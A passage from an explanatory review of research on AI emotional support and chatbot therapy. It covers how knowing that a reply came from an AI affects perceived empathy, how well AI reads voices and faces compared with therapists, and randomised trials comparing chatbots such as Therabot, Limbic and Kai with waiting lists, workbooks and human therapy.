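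In the first study, people chose the human deck 57.1% of the time but rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale. Undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies. When the researchers used human replies selected for quality, some by trained crisis responders, the AI's rating lead shrank to about 0.2 points and people chose the human deck 62.1% of the time. The pattern also held when people wrote about their own experiences and later received replies.

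If participants had wanted only the most comforting words, they should have chosen the AI deck more often as the 20 rounds went on. Either they were slow to learn, or they wanted something the ratings did not measure. Still, 57% is a mild preference for the human deck, and a quarter of the participants in the first study chose the AI deck most of the time. An experiment by Perry's team suggests a stronger preference. According to Nautilus, 40% of people in it said they were willing to wait up to two years for a human's reply. They did not have to wait that long, so the figure is better evidence of how strongly people feel than of what they would do.

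### Why the label costs trust

"Algorithm aversion" is people's reluctance to accept advice once they know that an algorithm produced it. A general dislike of machines does not explain the evidence well. In the experiments by Reis and colleagues, the AI label did not change ratings of how easy the advice was to understand. People who simply disliked AI would probably have rated it lower on everything.

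A second explanation is "uniqueness neglect", the belief that a machine will overlook what is particular about me. Reis and colleagues suggest that people might accept AI advice more readily if they knew it took their personal information into account. Uniqueness neglect could explain some of the distrust of medical advice from AI, and the parents who found chatbots' answers too general for their child made a similar complaint. It can't be the whole explanation, because in the experiments by Rubin's and Yin's teams the replies responded to each participant's own story and the label still lowered the ratings. Uniqueness neglect should also do the most damage to the sense of being understood, but in Zhao's replication the label did more harm to the sense that the author shared the participant's feelings and cared.

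That result fits a third explanation, that people value empathy partly because another mind feels something and makes an effort. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* sets out this argument. Listening takes time and energy for a friend but not for a chatbot. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, adds that empathy builds a relationship, so a person who needs help later knows whom to turn to.

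The evidence only partly fits the argument about effort. Wenger's participants thought the AI's replies had taken more effort than the human ones, presumably because the AI's were fuller. But in the second of the four studies, signs of effort did more to make people feel heard when a person had written the reply. So people seem to judge effort from the text, then give it more weight if they think a person made it.

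### Is preferring felt empathy a bias?

Reis and colleagues call their result an "anti-AI bias". "Bias" is the right word if the label carries no information, and in their experiment it carried none, because everyone read the same text. Outside the laboratory, an author's name tells readers things that the text can't. A mother who reads "I'm worried about him" can judge whether the sentence is clear, but not whether anyone is worried or whether the advice that follows is sound. In the experiment, the label changed ratings of empathy and reliability but not of clarity, which readers could check for themselves.

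Much of the label effect on empathy ratings looks like a reasonable correction. Psychologists who study empathy usually divide it into understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling and caring about the person. If chatbots don't share feelings or care, as most of these researchers assume, readers who lower a reply's empathy score on learning that a chatbot wrote it are rating it more accurately. Rubin and colleagues found that replies emphasising shared feeling and care accounted for most of the effect, which fits this explanation.

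*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to Perry, argues that the value of empathy can't depend only on how the recipient regards the person giving it. A parent's empathy is good for a child who doesn't recognise it, and therapy can help people who distrust psychologists. *In praise of empathic AI* (2024) points out that people tire and tend to avoid empathising with strangers, while ChatGPT did neither in the researchers' informal tests. Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, argues that AI models have learned from the consoling words of countless people and produce a kind of average without the clumsiness of individuals, which would mean the comfort in the words comes from people even though no particular person is offering it.

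These objections show that unfelt empathy may do some good, but not that someone who wants to be cared about is making a mistake, just as a good forgery doesn't show that a collector is wrong to want the original. But the argument from relationships is weaker for professionals than for friends, because a psychologist is paid, sees many other clients and will not ask the mother for help in return. The mother can reasonably expect attention, honest concern and a follow-up appointment from the psychologist.

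Some of the penalty is harder to justify. For *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, researchers described a doctor to 1,276 adults and told some of them that the doctor used AI. A doctor who used it only for administrative work scored 3.80 for empathy, against 4.00 for one whose description didn't mention AI, and people were less willing to make an appointment with the doctor who used it. Using AI for paperwork doesn't make a doctor care less about patients, and it might leave more time for them. Reis and colleagues also found low ratings for AI advice that a physician had checked, but those are less clearly unjustified, because a reader might suspect that the doctor barely looked at the AI's draft.

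It is reasonable to discount the AI's advice, as opposed to its sympathy, if that advice is wrong more often than a professional's, but none of these experiments measured that. If the mother wants to know whether to move her son's phone out of his room, it shouldn't matter that the chatbot isn't worried about him, unless worry makes advisers more careful.

Believing that no person is there can also help. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies of 3,341 employed US adults who talked about or imagined minor upsets, such as a rude remark. People who got support from an AI, or thought they had, were less afraid of being judged than people supported by a human, and felt better as a result. They also expected little empathy from AI, so its replies exceeded their expectations more than a person's did, which made the support seem more effective.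 Users of the chatbot Ash who mentioned shame described a similar relief.

Raveendhran and Foulk studied small slights from remote helpers who had no relationship with the participants, and measured feelings straight afterwards. They warn that expectations of AI may change as people get used to it. If people come to expect warmth from a chatbot, that warmth will no longer surprise them, though they may still find it easier to talk to something they believe can't think badly of them.

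## Can AI read non-verbal cues, and how much does missing them matter?

A chatbot that receives only text can't detect that someone typing "I'm fine" is crying. Cranston Warren, a clinical therapist at Loma Linda University in California, says AI lacks the "ability to read body language the way a trained clinician can". Some users of the chatbot Ash made the same complaint.

For the objection to hold, distress must show in people's faces, voices, posture and silences, and clinicians must notice these signs and interpret them correctly. AI must also misjudge people whom a clinician would have understood, because it does not receive the signs. This can happen only if the signs reveal something that the person's words, and a few good questions, would not have revealed.

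### What a person can notice in the room

Psychiatrists routinely record some of these signs in the mental state examination, a standard part of a psychiatric assessment that covers how patients look, move and speak as well as what they think. A patient with psychosis, a condition in which people may hear voices or lose touch with reality, may deny hearing anything and then stop mid-sentence as if listening to someone. Someone with an eating disorder may say she eats normally while her clothes hang off her. A man may say in a flat voice, without looking up, that he no longer thinks about suicide, and a clinician who notices this will ask again.

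When a child can't or won't say what is wrong, their behavior may be the only sign. A child may go quiet whenever the adult who is abusing them enters the room. A four-year-old who has no words for a frightening event may act it out repeatedly with dolls or start wetting the bed. A typed message leaves out much less when an adult is ready to write "I've been making myself sick after dinner".

Therapists can miss non-verbal cues when they work by video. Holzhaus, Meyer-Keirath and colleagues (2026), in *Therapists' experiences with non-verbal communication in videopsychotherapy*, interviewed 12 psychotherapists in Germany. Ten said they lost relevant information because they could not see gestures properly, such as fidgeting hands under the table. One realised that a patient was crying only when she heard sobs. Another met a patient in person after a long gap and was shocked at a physical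 decline that the camera had hidden. Two missed being able to smell patients, since body odour can be a sign that someone has stopped looking after themselves.

The therapists disagreed about how well they could read faces on screen. Five found their patients' expressions as easy to see as in person, given good light and a good connection, and three sometimes found them easier to analyse because the face filled the screen. These are the impressions of a dozen volunteers, out of more than 200 therapists the researchers contacted. The therapists described what they think they miss, but nobody checked whether missing it led them to a wrong judgement.

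### Do faces show what people feel?

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people make the commonly expected faces, such as a scowl for anger or a frown for sadness, more often than chance would produce, but not consistently enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the psychologist who led the review, told the Waisman Center (2019) that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. They also scowl when they are concentrating.

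To see how these two facts combine, suppose a boy is angry in 10 of every 100 moments and scowls in a quarter of those 10. He also scowls in a tenth of the other 90, because he is thinking or the sun is in his eyes. He then scowls 11 or 12 times, and only two or three of those scowls mean anger. An observer who treats every scowl as anger would be wrong about most of them.

Other researchers think faces are more informative than this. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports on how people in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 emotional videos. Their average facial reactions to a video very accurately predicted their average feelings about it, and facial movements had largely the same meaning in all three regions. But many Japanese expressions were subtler, and individuals varied a great deal. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because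 an average over many faces can be informative even when a single face, which is all a therapist has to work with, is not.

Context helps people interpret facial expressions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors showed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency, and viewers judged the faces differently when they also read the scenario. Knowing the person helps too. One of the German therapists was sure that a patient was playing with her hands out of view only because he had known her for a long time. So part of what looks like skill at reading bodies is knowledge of the patient's story and habits, some of which a patient can put into words.

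### How well do therapists read emotion?

Therapists are better than average at reading emotion, though the advantage is modest and their ordinary training may not improve it. In *Trainee psychotherapists' emotion recognition accuracy during 1.5 years of psychotherapy education*, Döllinger, Letellier and colleagues (2023) tested 49 trainee therapists and 105 other students at Stockholm University. Participants watched or listened to actors expressing twelve emotions, with nonsense syllables in place of words, and chose each emotion from a list. The researchers corrected the scores for overuse of any one answer, and a perfect score was 1. At the start of their clinical training, the trainees scored 0.45 and the other students 0.39. The trainees outscored the other students when they could hear a voice, but both groups scored 0.42 on silent video.

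After a year and a half of treating patients under supervision, the trainees still scored 0.45, and the other students had caught up with them. More than half of all participants did not return for the second test, which weakens the comparison. Döllinger and colleagues also cite an older study in which experienced therapists read emotion in a recorded session, with the words filtered out, much more accurately than students did, so experience may help even where a course does not. *Trainee psychotherapists' emotion recognition accuracy improves after training* reports that dedicated practice also helps.

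Feelings that people try to hide are harder to read. The Stockholm participants also looked at expressions that flashed up for a fifth of a second, which some psychologists believe reveal concealed emotion. The trainees scored 0.50 at first and 0.54 later, when the other students had overtaken them with 0.60. Experiments on lie detection have long found that people distinguish lies from truth only slightly better than chance. These results don't show that therapists are poor judges of their own patients, since a therapist who meets a patient every week has more to go on than a stranger judging a short clip. They do show that trained clinicians read body language imperfectly, and that is the standard AI has to match.

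### What voice and video models can do

Typed messages don't include a person's facial expressions or tone of voice, but the newest general-purpose models also accept sound and video. Some voice services still convert speech to text before the model processes it, which loses the tone. Others process the sound directly.

Piterman, Dery and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, gave three of Google's Gemini models short clips of body movements and of voices, and compared their answers with those of people who had judged the same clips. These are the shares of correct answers for the two newer models:

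| Clips | People | Gemini Pro 2 | Gemini Flash 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures, positive emotions | 76% | 85% | 80% |
| Gestures, negative emotions | 77% | 59% | 51% |
| Voice, positive emotions | 45% | 53% | 57% |
| Voice, negative emotions | 46% | 44% | 43% |

The models recognised emotions in voices about as well as people did, though people also found this hard. They did worse than people on gestures only for negative emotions, which matter most to a therapist. None of the three models ever recognised "hurt" from gestures, and they often mistook sadness for disgust. Piterman and colleagues call this a positivity bias. A chatbot with the same bias could watch a miserable teenager without noticing anything wrong, and then agree that everything was fine. Google has since released newer models, so the measured gap is probably out of date.

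Tests of newer audio models give mixed results. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) tested whether models consider how something is said, as well as the words, when they judge replies. On paired comparisons, OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 50.3%, no better than guessing. Gemini 3 Pro scored from 55% to 91%, depending on the test. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) tested whether models adapt their spoken replies to the speaker's situation and tone. Gemini Audio failed on 67 of 190 Chinese-language items, and 43% of those failures came from overlooking the speaker's tone.

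Models also judge changes in emotion against a reference recording more accurately than they label the emotion in a single utterance, according to *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026). The German therapist could make a similar comparison because he knew his patient's habits. A chatbot would need to keep recordings of a user's voice to do so.

Adding sound and video to words can help AI infer emotion, but the gains are modest and inconsistent. *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025) tested how well models could infer emotion from different parts of the same clips. They scored 54.8% from the words alone, 55.6% from the video, 47.2% from the sound and 61.0% from all three. *MME-Emotion* (2025) found that models built to handle sound, images and text together often did worse than models without sound. It suggests that these inputs sometimes conflict and that models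 combine them badly.

People are not very accurate on emotion-recognition tests either. In *Real-Time Emotion Recognition Performance of Mobile Devices*, participants posed emotions for a phone camera. Software identified the intended emotion 68% of the time, while three human raters were right 52% to 65% of the time and hardly agreed with one another. The software's lead doesn't mean much for therapy, because the participants were told to look sad or angry, whereas a depressed patient may be trying to hide those feelings.

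### Detecting depression from a voice

A more clinically relevant test is whether software can tell who is depressed. *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025) combined 105 studies of programs that analyse recorded speech. Most of the studies tried several methods, and accuracy averaged 81% for each study's best result and 66% for its worst. A tool in everyday use is unlikely to be more than 81% accurate. Nearly half of the studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect.

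Software that reads only the words detects depression about as well as software that analyses the voice. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found a pooled accuracy of 80% for written or transcribed language. The two reviews covered different studies, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that a voice reveals depression far better than a transcript does. About half of the studies in Maran's review defined depression by the patient's answers to a short questionnaire, which a text chatbot could give. The voice would be more useful than the questionnaire only for people who would not answer honestly.

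An accuracy of 81% would also produce many false alarms if a company or school tested everybody. Maran and colleagues put the share of people with depression worldwide at 3.8%, but on average about 46% of participants in the studies they reviewed were depressed. A tool that matched the best averages in the review would catch 84% of depressed people and clear 83% of the others. Among 1,000 people drawn at random, it would flag 32 of the 38 who are depressed and about 164 who are not, so only about one in six of the people flagged would be depressed.

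These tools may also fail for people unlike those whose data trained them. Participants in Maran's studies were 19 to 72 years old where ages were reported, so the results are a poor guide to how the tools would work for a 13-year-old. About three in ten studies came from China, and there are no large studies of how well a tool trained in one country or clinic works in another. Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025) note in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* that earlier research was mostly small studies under tightly controlled conditions. Their team includes employees of Ellipsis Health, which develops this technology.

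Because of disability or upbringing, a person's expression may not match what they feel. *Needed adaptations in psychological treatments for people with vision impairment*, which draws on advice from clients, relatives and professionals, warns that clients who cannot see may show an emotion they do not feel. One client hardly expressed emotions because the family never had. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face so that a contented person looks blank. A human professional can misread these people too, but can ask about the mismatch and remember the answer.

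### Therapy without the room

Telephone, video and text therapy remove many non-verbal cues but keep the therapist. If the cues were essential to treatment, patients should do worse without them.

On average, patients treated by video do not do measurably worse than those treated in person. *Comparing Video-Based and Face-to-Face Psychotherapy* (Meyer-Keirath, Wallis and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 randomised trials with 900 adults. Symptoms after treatment differed by 0.09 standard deviations in favour of meeting in person, a very small gap that chance could easily explain. The data are compatible with a moderate advantage for meeting in person (0.52) or a smaller one for video (0.33), and the paper rates the certainty of the evidence as low. An earlier pooled estimate, in *Implementation of Telemental Health Services Before COVID-19*, found a similarly small difference of 0.11.

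In their reply, *Supporting Video-Based Psychotherapy While Asking Who Benefits and Who Remains in Treatment*, Souza, Jansen and da Silva (2026) object that failing to find a difference does not prove that the two formats are equally good. They also want trials to report who drops out of each. Otherwise, the comparison might miss patients who quit video therapy because it feels remote.

One of the 12 trials, which treated people in Iran with medically unexplained chronic pain, did find a large difference. Patients who met their therapist in person improved and those on video did not, and the researchers blamed the lack of direct eye contact. This was also the only trial that didn't use cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that teaches people to test their thoughts and change their habits. That treatment may lose less over video than one that works through the feelings between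 patient and therapist. But a single trial can't separate the effects of the method, the illness and the setting.

Therapists can't see a client's face over the phone. In *Trainee Therapists' Perceptions of a Blended Intervention to Promote Resilience*, seven trainee therapists used both phone and video. All of them felt they could sense emotions either way, but four found it harder to judge a client's mental state by phone.

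Text removes more non-verbal cues than video does. *Message-Based vs Video-Based Psychotherapy for Depression* (Pullmann, Rouvere and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 850 adults to a weekly video session or to unlimited messages with a therapist. By the fifth week, 28.9% of the message group and 27.7% of the video group had responded to treatment, and outcomes remained similar after that. The researchers had expected messaging to do better because patients could write when a problem came up. At least one of the researchers works for Talkspace, which sells therapy by message. Everyone in the trial received therapy, so the trial can't show how many would have improved without any.

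This is the best evidence that adults with depression can get useful help from someone who never sees or hears them. But it is limited to people with mild to moderate depression, according to The Star's *Study finds evidence that text-based therapy eases depression* (2025). The video trials covered only adults and excluded crisis treatment. Half of them studied post-traumatic stress, mostly in American veterans and others exposed to war, and only one studied an eating disorder. Meyer-Keirath and colleagues say that research on psychosis is also scarce. So the trials largely leave out the patients for whom being seen by a therapist would matter most, including a suicidal person in crisis, someone who is hiding an illness and a child who cannot explain what is wrong.

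For the patients they do cover, little is lost, probably because therapists ask questions. Six of the 12 German therapists said that on video they put more into words and checked more often how a patient was feeling. A silence or a tear is useful mainly because it prompts a question, and a chatbot can be built to ask "Has anything happened at school?" without seeing a tear. The mother of the sleepless 13-year-old could then tell it about school, but not about a sign she had never noticed. The therapists who saw patients both on video and in person also recommended occasional in-person meetings, which a chatbot cannot offer. Whether it matters that a person is asking is a separate issue from missing cues.

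### The price of letting AI watch

A chatbot needs a camera or microphone to read a child's face or voice. It would probably judge best if it recorded the child often and kept the recordings, since models are better at noticing change than at labelling a single moment. A company would then hold long-term recordings of a child who may not understand the recording. Being recorded could also drive away people who chose a chatbot because it is anonymous and cannot see them.

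The European Union's AI Act bans systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons, in the wording quoted by the law firm Wiggin. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains that the European Commission's guidelines on the ban allow software to detect that someone is smiling, but not to conclude that the person is happy. That distinction fits the evidence that facial expressions are a weak guide to feelings.

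The Commission reads the ban as covering inferences from bodily data such as faces and voices, so it doesn't apply to a school chatbot that detects sadness from typed words. A chatbot that detected sadness in a pupil's voice would need to qualify for the medical or safety exception. A school could argue that detecting depression is a medical purpose, but that argument would be harder to make if the chatbot only tracked pupils' moods.

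The AI Act's ban applies in schools and workplaces but not at home, so it would not stop a company from offering the mother an app that listens to her son's voice every evening. Other laws might stop it, because the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system outside the Act's bans can still be unlawful under the EU's data protection rules.

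## Does support work less well without a human being?

The trials of therapy by video and text message took away much of what therapists could see and hear, but every patient still had a therapist. To find out whether the person matters, researchers have to keep the treatment and take away the therapist. They did this for years with internet self-help programmes, and since 2025 they have also published trials of generative chatbots.

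### How well the bond predicts recovery

The usual argument for needing a person rests on the therapeutic alliance. According to *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, the psychologist Edward Bordin defined the alliance as a bond plus agreement on goals and tasks, a definition that applies to different schools of therapy. To measure it, researchers usually ask clients to fill in a version of the Working Alliance Inventory. Clients rate statements about their therapist, such as that the two of them agree on what to work on or that the therapist likes them. The score is the average rating, which runs from 1 to 5 on the common short form.

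Flückiger and colleagues (2018) combined 295 studies of more than 30,000 courses of therapy, some in person and some over the internet. They found a correlation of 0.278 between the alliance and how well clients were doing at the end, as *Psychotherapy Works* reports. Squaring the correlation shows that alliance scores account for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. The rest goes with other factors, including how ill people were at the start. Even so, if both scores follow bell curves, about 59% of clients with an above-average alliance have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of the rest.

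The link between alliance and treatment outcome may be weaker for children and adolescents than for adults. *Psychotherapy Works* calls it comparable, but *Alliance and Treatment Outcome in Family-Involved Treatment for Youth Problems* lists earlier meta-analyses of youth therapy with correlations of 0.14 to 0.22, which account for only 2% to 5% of the variation in outcomes.

None of this shows that the bond causes recovery. Most of the studies measured the alliance once, during treatment, and a client who is already sleeping better by then may like her therapist for that reason. People who get on easily with others may also recover more easily, whoever treats them. Researchers can't settle the question with a randomized trial, because they can't randomly assign people to a good relationship. *Synchrony in Psychotherapy* adds that the alliance fits badly with the medical model, in which a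 treatment works regardless of who provides it, as antibiotics do.

Some evidence suggests that the bond helps. Therapists who build better alliances on average also get somewhat better results, which a single client's temperament can't easily explain. Studies that measured the alliance repeatedly found that when it improved, the client's symptoms tended to be lower at the next session, even after allowing for the reverse effect. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) cites these studies alongside others in which the alliance and symptoms influenced each other.

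### Internet therapy with and without a guide

Internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy divides treatment into written modules. Someone with depression might read one a week, write down a gloomy thought and check it against what happened. In the guided version, a therapist or coach reads the exercises and writes back, which takes about 20 minutes per client each week. The unguided version uses the same modules, but nobody replies.

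People improve somewhat without a human guide. Across 34 trials of unguided programmes for depression, the effect was 0.31 standard deviations over control groups, according to *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*. The effect fell to 0.22 after the researchers dropped the trials with a high risk of bias and corrected for unpublished ones.

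Human guidance often adds to the benefit. *A Web- and Mobile App–Based Mental Health Promotion Intervention* cites an older meta-analysis of 12 depression studies that found an effect of 0.61 with human support and 0.25 without it. These figures come from different studies, so the supported programmes may simply have been better. Direct comparisons give a smaller difference. *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* reports that guidance added 0.26 in ten trials of self-help for eating disorders.

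The widest review, *Providing Human Support for the Use of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, covers 31 meta-analyses with 45 estimates of the effect of adding human support. Of these, 22 significantly favoured supported programmes, 4 favoured unsupported ones and 19 showed no clear difference. For anxiety, support mostly made no difference.

Self-help for depression seems to work as well as ordinary therapy when someone guides the patient through it. *Psychological Treatment of Depression in Primary Care* describes an analysis of 155 studies of cognitive behavioural therapy that found no significant difference between guided self-help and individual, group or telephone sessions. So many people with depression may need no more human contact than a few emails a week.

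The guide may not need much training either. *Coach-Facilitated Web-Based Therapy Compared With Information About Web-Based Resources* argues that highly trained clinicians add no apparent benefit in this role, and that coaches, some of them students, can do it. Its evidence is thin, because the trial it cites found a clinician's support no better than none, which casts as much doubt on the value of support as on the value of training.

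Human guidance has a clearer effect on whether people finish a programme than on how much they improve. *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* reports lower adherence and more drop-out in unguided programmes. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* cites drop-out as high as 96% without human guidance, though that is the extreme. *Self-directed Technology-Based Therapeutic Methods for Adult Patients Receiving Mental Health Services* describes two relevant trials. In one, for generalised anxiety, people who received phone calls or emails were more likely to complete the programme, but their anxiety improved no more than other people's. In the other, for depression, guided clients were doing better than unguided clients at four months but not at twelve.

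One explanation, called supportive accountability, is that people persist because someone will notice if they stop. A client who knows that her therapist will read her exercises on Thursday has a reason to finish them by then. An automatic reminder gives her less reason, because nobody is waiting for the answer. This would explain why a student coach can be enough. It also suggests that a chatbot will have trouble keeping people going, however good its replies are.

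### When AI writes the guide's messages

Hlynsson and colleagues tested whether AI could take over the guide's job. They recruited 263 Swedish adults with social anxiety for a nine-week internet programme. Of these, 88 received weekly written feedback from a therapist and 88 from an OpenAI model. Another 44 worked through the programme with no feedback, and 43 were on a waiting list. Ten of the 13 therapists were students in their last term of clinical training. A licensed psychologist read every AI message before it went out and changed none of them.

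The researchers also told about half of the people in each feedback group that a human wrote the messages and the others that an AI did, whether or not it was true. Everyone had agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them.

On a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 68, people who received any version of the programme scored 13.6 points better than the waiting list, which is a large effect. People with AI feedback scored 1.15 points worse than people with human feedback, a gap that chance could easily explain. But the plausible range ran from 3.6 points in the AI's favour to 5.9 points in the therapists', and the researchers had decided in advance that a disadvantage of 3.3 would be too much, so they could not conclude that AI feedback is as good. They had planned for 480 participants but stopped early, and only about half of those in the feedback groups answered the final questionnaire.

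A more serious problem is that the self-help group, which got no feedback, did about as well as the people who got it. If neither kind of feedback helped, we can't learn much by comparing them. But only 20 of the 44 people in the self-help group gave final answers, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from feedback.

The trial gives little support to the idea that people persist only when a human supports them. Of the 88 people in each group, 48 completed the final questionnaire, whether their feedback came from AI or a human. The label made no difference either, since 46 people told "human" and 46 told "AI" answered the closing question about who wrote their messages. However, answering a researcher's questionnaire is not the same as doing the exercises, and the participants knew that a research team was following them.

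Beliefs about the author mattered less here than in the experiments with single replies. Before treatment, 74% of people rated human feedback as more credible, but what the researchers told them about the author had no detectable effect on their symptoms or alliance scores. The deception only partly worked. On a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human), people who were told the author was human gave an average of 46.5. They may also have cared less than psychologists expect, since only about a fifth wanted to know who had really written the messages when the researchers offered to tell them. One of the researchers, Per Carlbring, has received honoraria from OpenAI.

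### Therabot and its waiting list

Researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States have been developing Therabot since 2019. It was the first generative therapy chatbot to go through a randomised trial. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (*NEJM AI*, 2025), compared 106 adults who were given Therabot with 104 on a waiting list. The participants had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for four more. They sent 260 messages on average and spent about six hours with it.

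Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports a 51% average reduction in symptoms among Therabot users with depression. That figure doesn't account for the improvement among people on the waiting list. *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal from National Elf Service, reports that Therabot users improved by 6.1 points on a 27-point depression questionnaire after four weeks, compared with 2.6 for people on the waiting list. After eight weeks the figures were 7.9 and 4.2. Only the difference can be credited to Therabot, and at eight weeks it was less than half of its users' improvement. That is still a worthwhile benefit, and for anxiety and weight concerns Therabot's lead at four weeks was about 0.8 standard deviations.

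People tend to join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many would feel better a month later whatever they did. Comparing them with people on a waiting list accounts for this, but it can't show which part of the treatment produced the rest of the improvement. Besides talking to Therabot, its users had a daily prompt and the hope that comes with starting a treatment, and a good workbook might have helped as much. The comparison may also favour the chatbot, because people who know that treatment is coming may put off looking for other help. Everyone in the trial also knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms.

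The trial's main limitation is that it compared the chatbot with a waiting list, so it can't show how the chatbot compares with a therapist. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, called the results comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy", but no group in the trial received that therapy, so the comparison relies on other studies of other people. But a waiting list is roughly the right comparison for Kenneth Colby's argument, which concerned people with no therapist.

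Therabot also had human supervision. Staff reviewed its messages after it had sent them, stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user's suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. Michael Heinz, who led the trial with Jacobson, concluded that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

### Chatbots against other kinds of help

When researchers compare a chatbot with another form of self-help instead of a waiting list, the chatbot's advantage in reducing symptoms tends to disappear. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to use either Limbic Care, an app that delivers exercises through conversation, or a digital workbook with the same exercises. Over six weeks,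 people opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent about 61 minutes on it, compared with 16 on the workbook. Yet depression scores fell by 2.7 points in both groups, and anxiety scores fell by 2.5 points with the app and 3.1 with the workbook.

Conversation made people return more often, but the extra use did not improve their symptoms. An hour in six weeks may be too little to matter. Anxiety improved more among people who chose the app's more structured sessions, but they may have been more motivated to begin with. The trial had no waiting-list group, so it also can't show that either tool worked better than the passing of time. The researchers work for Limbic, the app's maker, so they had no obvious reason to play down its effect on symptoms.

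Designing a chatbot specifically for therapy may matter less than its makers suppose. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot called ChatMind with ChatGPT and with no help at all, over three weeks, in 147 adults. Both chatbots reduced depression more than no help did on one of two questionnaires, by almost the same amount (0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations). Neither was clearly better than no help for anxiety or well-being, and neither outperformed the other. Only 39% of ChatMind users completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of ChatGPT users, but the ChatGPT users reported their own sessions, while the ChatMind app recorded them. The trial was a pilot, too small to detect modest differences.

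Comparisons with human-led treatment are rarer. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes a trial in which four weeks with Woebot, an older chatbot, reduced depression about as much as a therapy group led by a clinician. The reported results include no significance test, so the trial is weak evidence that the two are equally effective.

A far larger trial took place in Israel in 2025. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, assigned 995 distressed university students to a chatbot called Kai, to weekly group therapy with a licensed psychologist, or to a waiting list, for 12 weeks. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, give fuller results for what appears to be the same trial,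 though with 977 students. These are the average scores, where higher means worse:

| Group | Anxiety before | Anxiety after 12 weeks | Depression before | Depression after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 7.64 | 6.72 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.15 | 7.88 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 7.91 | 8.90 |

Kai's users clearly did better on anxiety than people in group therapy, but that was because anxiety rose in the therapy groups exactly as it did on the waiting list. Kai's users improved by less than one point on a 21-point scale. Anat Shoshani, who led the trial, said it took place during a prolonged period of national stress, which probably explains why the other groups got worse.

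This group therapy did not reduce anxiety, but a different format might have. Each group had about 20 students and met for 90 minutes, which leaves four or five minutes per person. Kai's users could talk to it one-on-one at any hour and spent about 82 minutes a week with it. Group therapy did reduce depression more than the waiting list, and the difference between Kai and group therapy was too small to meet the researchers' threshold for significance. Neither treatment reduced symptoms of post-traumatic stress more than waiting did.

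Dolan (2026) reports in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the chatbot's maker, and that Kai's users became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. In the Limbic trial, by contrast, people in both groups became more likely to want a human therapist. Losing interest in therapy makes sense for someone whose mild anxiety a chatbot has relieved, but it would be dangerous for someone whose illness is getting worse.

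Pooled results for chatbots are better for depression than for anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a moderate effect on depression in ten studies (0.40 standard deviations) and almost none on anxiety in eight (0.03). *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* found a similar split across 14 studies, with steady short-term gains for depression and mixed results for anxiety. The lack of a human is unlikely to explain the weak results on anxiety, because anxiety is also the condition for which human guidance adds least to internet therapy. These averages may not apply to newer systems, since Therabot and Kai did reduce anxiety compared with waiting. Most reviews have examined older chatbots, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in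 *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*.

### What an alliance score means for a chatbot

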